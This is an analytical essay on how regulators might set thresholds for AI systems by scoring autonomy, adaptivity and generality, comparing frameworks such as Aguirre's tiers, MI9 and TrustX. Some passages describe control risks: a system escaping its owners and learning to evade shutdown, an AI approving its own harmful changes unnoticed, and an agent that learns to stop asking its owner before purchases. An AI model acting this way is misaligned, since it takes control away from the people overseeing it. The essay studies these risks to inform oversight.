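### When the danger comes from outside the model

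Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that tests of a model before release miss a growing share of what people can do with it. They describe three main sources of extra capability:

- **Inference gain** comes from letting a model do more computation when it answers. With one such technique, a small Qwen model performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
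- **Systems gain** comes from tools, instructions and software around the model. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- **Asset gain** comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws. Experiments with specialised data have shown improvements equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute.

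This is a strong argument against relying on a single threshold for models, and it favours some thresholds on systems in use. It only partly supports separate limits on autonomy, adaptivity and generality. Systems gain often increases autonomy, because tools let a model act. But extra computation may only make the same chatbot better at chemistry, and a secret database may make it better at one kind of hacking. A capability test of the finished system would cover both cases, if the testers had the database.

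Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still matters most, since many impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as cheaper models improve, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level, even if the best systems still need the best models. They would keep model tests and add other oversight, including limits on what agents may access and duties for companies that build much stronger systems from someone else's model. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if its customers took on more responsibility. The point about capability holds regardless, because a developer cannot test tools that nobody has built yet.

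Thresholds on systems would cover far more companies than thresholds on models. Goemans and colleagues would focus on systems that add a lot of capability, especially in coding, AI research and cybersecurity, but they acknowledge that finding them among so many would be hard. That filter would also miss the online shop whose small model issues refunds, because the shop has given the model freedom without making it more skilled. An autonomy threshold would cover the shop, but it would also cover many harmless ones.

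Even thresholds on systems would miss some harms. Goemans and colleagues describe "diffusion effects", which arise when many systems interact or share a flaw. In small German petrol markets, margins rose only when every station had adopted pricing software, so an inspector examining one station's program might have found nothing wrong.

### Facts, costs and values

More evidence could settle some of these disagreements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) separates problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. There is no consensus on how autonomy, adaptivity and generality are linked. Researchers could take twenty models released in the same six months, give them the same tools and memory, and measure their time horizons, breadth and drift. If one score predicted all three, the case for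 separate capability tests would be much weaker. Better incident records would show how much damage comes from unchecked agents in ordinary work, compared with the weapons and cyberattacks that companies already test for.

Other disagreements are about the burden of extra thresholds. Suppose each of three thresholds wrongly includes 5% of harmless systems. If they all include the same systems, the total is still 5%, but if their mistakes are independent, it is about 14%. Extra thresholds catch few additional systems, dangerous or harmless, when autonomy, adaptivity and generality rise together, and more of both when they diverge. The tests also cost money. A large AI company could probably afford a year-long simulation of memory, but a ten-person firm that sells a scheduling assistant could not.

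The hardest disagreement is about how much harm to accept in return for useful systems, and better measurement would not resolve it. Two regulators could agree that an unsupervised agent will make one serious mistake a year and save its customers 50,000 hours of work, but still disagree about whether to allow it.

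## How could separate thresholds be written, and which systems would they catch?

A rule on autonomy, adaptivity and generality needs a way to score each property and a way to combine the three scores into a decision. Depending on how the scores are combined, plausible rules applied to the same five systems with the same scores could cover all five, two or only one.

### Five systems under three rules

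Suppose an assessor scores each property from 0 to 3. The levels are illustrative, but the adaptivity column follows the four levels of learning that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe.

| Score | Autonomy | Adaptivity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only answers requests | Never changes | One task |
| 1 | Proposes actions for a person to approve | Learns within a session | A family of related tasks |
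| 2 | Acts alone but asks before serious steps | Keeps notes between sessions | Several fields |
| 3 | Takes serious steps alone | Changes its own weights or rules through use | Most kinds of computer work |

The five systems are:

- a trading program like Knight Capital's order router
- a price-setter that retrains itself on each day's sales, with a manager who approves its prices every morning
- a chatbot that forgets each conversation when it ends
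- a coding agent that works alone overnight and remembers nothing once the job is done
- a personal agent that answers email and books travel, keeps notes about its owner, and asks before spending money

| System | Scores (autonomy, adaptivity, generality) | Any score of 3 | At least 2 on everything | Total of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 3, 0, 0 | Covered | Missed | Missed |
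| Price-setter | 1, 3, 0 | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Chatbot | 0, 1, 3 | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Coding agent | 3, 1, 3 | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Personal agent | 2, 2, 3 | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Requiring a score of at least 2 on every axis leaves out the coding agent, which is highly autonomous and general, only because it has no lasting memory. Requiring a total score of at least 6 includes the coding agent but leaves out the trading program and the price-setter, even though narrow systems like these have already cost people money.

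There are 64 possible combinations of scores. The first rule covers 37 of them, the second 8 and the third 20. Real systems are not spread evenly across the combinations, so these figures don't predict how many products each rule would cover. The first rule is the broadest, but it misses a system that scores 2 on all three axes. All three rules miss the drug-discovery model that listed toxic molecules, since it would score 0 on every axis.

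### Requiring several properties at once

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, places the greatest danger where autonomy, generality and intelligence are all high. "Intelligence" here is close to capability. It means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. The proposed duties depend mainly on how many of the three are strong:

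| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
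| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, plus requirements such as cybersecurity and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Also above 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training or 10<sup>20</sup> a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited in the same way |

In Aguirre's examples, trading bots and driverless cars have strong autonomy, GPT-4 has strong generality, and AlphaFold has strong intelligence. MuZero, a program that learned several games, has both generality and intelligence, which would put it in RT-2. A driverless car would also be in RT-2 if it drove as well as an expert.

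Today's best coding agents would probably fall into RT-3, since they complete long jobs alone in many fields, often at expert level. But a developer could dispute that they work at expert level by citing Epoch AI's finding that none of six leading models met its standard for staff on any task. The definition of "expert" could therefore determine whether a company has to register a model or get permission to train it.

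Aguirre would also hold developers strictly liable for systems that are strong in all three properties, so victims would not have to prove fault. The law already treats carriers of explosives this way. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough safety guarantees. Aguirre hopes this would push companies towards safer designs, and expects many to avoid building the most dangerous kind.

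This makes sense for Aguirre's main concern, losing control of a system that can outmanoeuvre people. Such a system would need skill, breadth and freedom, so removing any one of them should help. It makes less sense for a runaway trading program, which needs only freedom to cause harm. RT-1 allows for safety cases here but doesn't require them.

Aguirre adds in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably go into a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. That exception is sensible, but it amounts to a capability threshold for one dangerous field. Because Aguirre treats adaptability as part of generality, the price-setter's ability to learn new ways of doing its single task would not affect its tier.

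### Letting scores offset one another

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework for supervising AI agents while they work, use an average. The team, from the bank Barclays, scores agents from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria, with four under each of three headings:

- **Autonomy:** planning, managing goals, using tools and deciding without approval.
- **Adaptability:** changing strategy, learning from results, responding to new surroundings and adjusting to other people or agents.
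- **Continuity:** keeping memories, carrying work across sessions, tracking complex situations and accumulating knowledge.

Lasting change can therefore raise the score under two headings, while breadth has no heading. The formula for the index simplifies to

index = total score / 36

An index up to 0.25 puts an agent in the lowest of four tiers. The other cut-offs are 0.50 and 0.75, and agents in higher tiers get more controls and more frequent monitoring.

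An agent with full marks for autonomy and zero for everything else would score 12/36, or 0.33, which is in the second-lowest tier. Knight's router, the program that lost $460 million, might get 3 points for trading without approval and 1 each for following a fixed sequence of steps, using its tools in a set order and keeping track of its orders. Its total of 6/36, or 0.17, would put it in the lowest tier. The top tier requires at least 28 points, so full marks under two headings would not be enough to reach it.

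Wang and colleagues weight the headings equally because each covers a different problem and needs different controls. They point out that an autonomous agent that doesn't adapt has different risks from an adaptive agent that keeps no memory. This is a good argument for keeping the scores separate, because averaging them can give both agents the same number.

More usefully, MI9 can change an agent's score while the agent is running. In one example, a customer service agent starts rewriting a company's refund policy during live chats. MI9 recalculates the agent's score as 0.71, which puts it in a higher tier and turns on a monitor for drift.

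In tests on 1,033 scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% for the better of two existing combinations of tools. But language models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and marked the results. The tests also didn't measure whether MI9's tiers put the right agents under the closest supervision.

### Treating one high score as enough

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) takes the opposite position, that low scores should not offset a high one, however many there are. It scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, memory, reversibility, access to other systems and the sensitivity of the data. A score of 3 on any dimension puts an agent in the top tier, as does "observer" autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale.

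The framework also calculates an average, but in practice an agent's tier depends only on its highest score. An agent is in the lowest tier only if every dimension scores 1, in which case the average must also be 1. A single 2 is enough for the middle tier, and a single 3 is enough for the top.

Liu and colleagues apply the scheme to seven typical kinds of agent. Four fall in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the bottom. A decision-support tool has an average score of only 1.42 but falls in the top tier because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records. An assistant that only looks up information falls in the middle tier, partly because it remembers the current session.

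Under a rule like this, one doubtful score can change a system's tier. Liu and colleagues give their typical transaction agent a 1 for authority to act, the score for systems that only read or advise. Yet they describe these agents as making purchases and payments, and full authority over transactions scores a 3 on their scale. If the agent has that authority, it belongs in the top tier, along with four of the other six.

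They acknowledge that critics may find the framework too restrictive. Their example is software that listens to doctors' consultations and drafts notes, which Britain's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. They reply that spotting a serious risk early lets developers build protections that help a product last. That is plausible for any single product, but when most agents are in the top tier, the tier no longer helps a supervisor with limited time decide which to check first.

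### How risks combine

The choice between these rules depends on how the properties cause harm, and on how steeply the danger rises with each point. Suppose each extra point makes harm ten times as likely. If every property causes harm by its own route, the risks add:

relative risk = 10<sup>autonomy</sup> + 10<sup>adaptivity</sup> + 10<sup>generality</sup>

If each property makes the others more dangerous, they multiply:

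relative risk = 10<sup>autonomy</sup> × 10<sup>adaptivity</sup> × 10<sup>generality</sup> = 10<sup>total score</sup>

| System | Scores | If risks add | If risks multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | 3, 0, 0 | 1,002 | 1,000 |
| A system at 2 on everything | 2, 2, 2 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| Personal agent | 2, 2, 3 | 1,200 | 10,000,000 |

If the risks add, the highest score accounts for nearly all the danger, so a rule that catches any score of 3 works well, and missing the system that scores 2 on every axis is tolerable. If the risks multiply, the total score is the right measure, and the personal agent is 10,000 times as dangerous as the trading program. Requiring at least 2 on every axis suits a harm that can happen only when all three properties are present, such as a system escaping its owners, supporting itself in many ways and learning to evade each attempt to stop it.

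The factor of ten is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Both patterns probably exist. Knight's loss needed only one property, whereas an agent that learns a bad habit does more damage if nobody reviews its actions. A rule-maker could cover both patterns by including any system with a 3 on any axis or a total of at least 6. That would add only one combination to the first rule's 37, but it would not make the rule any narrower.

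### Cut-offs that move

Fixed scores also go out of date. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) proposes tracking systems along continuous scales for who makes the decisions, how independently the system runs and who answers for the results. Adaptivity isn't one of the scales, but a change in a system's behaviour could appear as movement along any of them.

They suggest four points at which supervision should change:

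- People can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.
- Understanding how the system works is no longer enough, so supervisors must check its results.
- A system that gave advice starts making decisions.
- The combined behaviour of many systems matters more than that of any one.

A hospital could watch for the third by recording how often doctors override a diagnostic program. If they rejected 15% of its suggestions in January and 2% in December, the program may have gained real authority over patients without an update or a change in its official role. The drop could also mean that the program became more accurate, so the hospital would need to check whether doctors still reject wrong suggestions in test cases.

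Engin and Hand would let regulators adjust the cut-offs as evidence accumulates, much as banks change the credit score they require for a loan. One objection is that companies need to know which rules will apply to a product that takes years to build. Engin and Hand reply that companies could rely on a published process for changing the cut-offs, even if the cut-offs moved. They also warn against reacting to every small fluctuation, and would keep fixed categories such as the EU's risk tiers as a base.

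The reply is only partly convincing. A bank can tighten its lending standards quickly, but a regulator that tried to lower a cut-off would face lobbying from companies just below it. Engin and Hand acknowledge that the scales still need validated measures, without which disputes over the cut-off would be hard to settle.

### Systems that improve themselves

A further difficulty is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. This combines autonomy with something like adaptivity, but the improved system may be a new model, so a rule about how a released system changes could miss it. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, says self-improvement is not dangerous by itself but could be if combined with a lack of human control over rogue agents.

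There is no agreement on where to draw a line for recursive self-improvement. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) states that there are no agreed signals for when to monitor more closely, coordinate a response or pause development. The institute, an American non-profit, is working on such signals with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as its partner. Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

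Asking about configurations is helpful because the same model can play very different parts in research. It might fix a researcher's code, or it might choose the experiments, run them and judge the results. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Starts Building Itself"), offers a concrete scale:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
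| 2 | Optimises towards a goal that people have fixed | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own ideas and changes the system's structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself through the whole cycle | No unsupervised development; top-level security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

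The commentary adds four "gates", which limit what an AI may change, restrict its access to important resources, prevent one system from controlling every stage of the cycle, and require human approval before any major change goes into use. The third is especially valuable because an AI that both proposed and evaluated changes could approve a harmful one without anybody noticing.

Level 4 no longer seems remote, because Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. But Levels 3 and 4 may be hard to tell apart, since a company would have to decide what counts as "most" of its research.

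A simpler option is to forbid any AI system from improving itself without explicit human approval, a red line that *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) attributes to an international group of scientists. Its weakness is the number of approvals it could require. If it applied to a system that retrained every five hours, as Cursor's Composer does, someone would have to approve nearly five versions a day and might soon stop reading the test results.

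### Matching duties to properties

A rule based on any score of 3 would be less burdensome if a high score brought only the duties relevant to that property. Wang and colleagues suggest part of this division, with permission controls for autonomy, behavioural monitoring for adaptability and checks on stored information for continuity. Extended to generality, it might look like this:

| Property | At a score of 2 | Added at a score of 3 |
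|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Approval before irreversible steps | An automatic limit on actions or money between human decisions |
| Adaptivity | Regular tests with the stored memory in place, and a way to delete bad notes | Tests before each update takes effect, a limit on total decline and a way to restore an earlier version |
| Generality | A declared list of uses, with tests for each | Tests for dangerous abilities outside the declared uses |

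The trading program would then need an automatic limit but no memory tests, and the chatbot would need broad testing but no spending cap. The personal agent would face requirements on all three axes, but only the lighter ones for autonomy and adaptivity. TrustX instead prescribes controls for the whole tier, so an agent that reached the top tier because of one high score could face outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and might need approval from the company's board.

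MI9 includes software that checks for approvals by tracking sequences of actions. In its example, the software reports a violation if a manager doesn't approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. It would be safer to hold the transfer until the manager approves it, because an automated system can act many times in 60 seconds. Knight's router, for example, could make about 90,000 trades in that time.

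When something does go wrong, MI9 has four responses short of shutting an agent down:

1. Watch it more closely and ask people to check risky decisions.
2. Let it finish its current task but not plan new ones.
3. Take away some of its tools, or let it read records but not change them.
4. Move it to an isolated environment where its tools only appear to work.

This is useful for agents that can't safely stop halfway through a job.

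Re-testing is harder to specify. MI9 compares what an agent does now with what it used to do when pursuing the same goal, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. For an old pattern of behaviour *P*, a new pattern *Q* and their average *M*, it is

divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with nothing in common.

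Suppose a compliance agent used to raise an alert in 10% of cases and now does so in 5%. Its alert rate has halved, but the divergence is only about 0.007, so even a limit that looked strict, such as 0.05, would miss the change. The test has to set separate limits for important actions, as change plans for medical devices do for accuracy.

Declared scope has a different weakness, because a company can describe a general model as a narrow product. Aguirre's exemption for narrow systems deals with this by requiring a fixed, limited set of tasks that developers specifically designed and trained the system to do. A general chatbot with an instruction to discuss only recipes would not qualify. That seems right, since a user might get around the instruction.

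Separate duties can also miss interactions between the axes. The personal agent might learn that its owner always approves purchases under $50 and make a note to stop asking. Its adaptivity would then have increased its autonomy without anyone changing a setting. The approval rule therefore has to be kept outside the agent's memory, so that nothing the agent learns can alter it.

### Splitting systems and shaving scores

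A company could avoid a threshold by splitting the personal agent into separate programs for email, travel and shopping, with a shared store of notes. Each program might score (2, 0, 1) and the store (0, 2, 0). No rule would cover any of the parts, even though the owner would notice no difference.

TrustX gives a group of agents the highest tier that any member has. This prevents a dangerous agent from getting a lower tier by being grouped with harmless ones, but it misses danger that comes from the combination. Aguirre's method of counting compute goes further by including every computation that could have affected an output, even in other models, and stopping only where a person has made a significant change. If three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, contributed to one answer, the total would be at least 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, which exceeds the cap.

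A similar test for the three properties would treat everything that runs between one significant human decision and the next as a single system. The email, travel and shopping programs would count as one system if they passed work to one another automatically. The test would not penalise every divided system, and Aguirre recommends building powerful tools from limited parts, provided that people can understand and supervise how the parts work together. A company could still try to have its programs counted separately by having an employee change a word at each step, so inspectors would have to judge whether the human contribution was real. The test would also be hard to apply when different companies owned the parts.

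Developers could also lower a system's score just enough to avoid a rule. The personal agent would escape the rule requiring at least 2 on every axis if its maker erased its notes every night. It would have to lose two points to escape the rule based on a total of 6, but it could escape the rule based on any 3 by covering fewer subjects, so that it scored 2 for generality. Continuous tracking of the kind Engin and Hand propose could expose a product that stayed just below a cut-off while its users gave it more and more tasks, but someone would still have to decide when they had given it too many.

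Some of these changes would make systems safer. An agent whose memory is erased each night can't accumulate bad habits, so a threshold that encouraged this design would do some good. Evasion is a problem when a change lowers a system's score without making the system less dangerous.

### The cost to small developers

Aguirre offers small developers a simple exemption from strict liability. They need only give credible estimates that a model stays under a compute limit at least ten times lower than the caps, which for training means at most 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But a modified model's total includes the compute used to train the original. A ten-person company that adapted a leading model would have to count nearly all of that model's compute and might lose the exemption. It would then have to show that its product was weak, narrow, passive or safe, and get an agency or accredited auditor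 to agree.

TrustX could also be expensive, because its middle tier calls for controls such as a kill switch and enhanced monitoring, and a simple assistant reaches that tier if it remembers the current session. MI9 needs software that records an agent's plans and memories as well as its actions, but a small company that rents a model from a larger one may be able to see only the actions.

The duties vary greatly in cost. A spending limit takes a few lines of code. Repeating a fixed set of tests costs more, especially if people have to mark the answers, and most small companies could not search for dangerous abilities in every field. It would make sense for the developer of the underlying model to do that search once and share the results. A small company using the model would then test what it had added, such as new tools or a memory, and limit what its agent could do.

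Exempting small companies would be simpler than exempting low-stakes agents, but riskier, because three people can run a trading program that moves millions of dollars. A rule based on stakes could, for example, exempt any agent that can't spend more than $500 a day or make a permanent change to anyone's records. That would exempt the scheduling assistant and most household gadgets, but also a chatbot that gives medical advice, so the rule would need another condition to cover harm that people do to themselves on an agent's advice.
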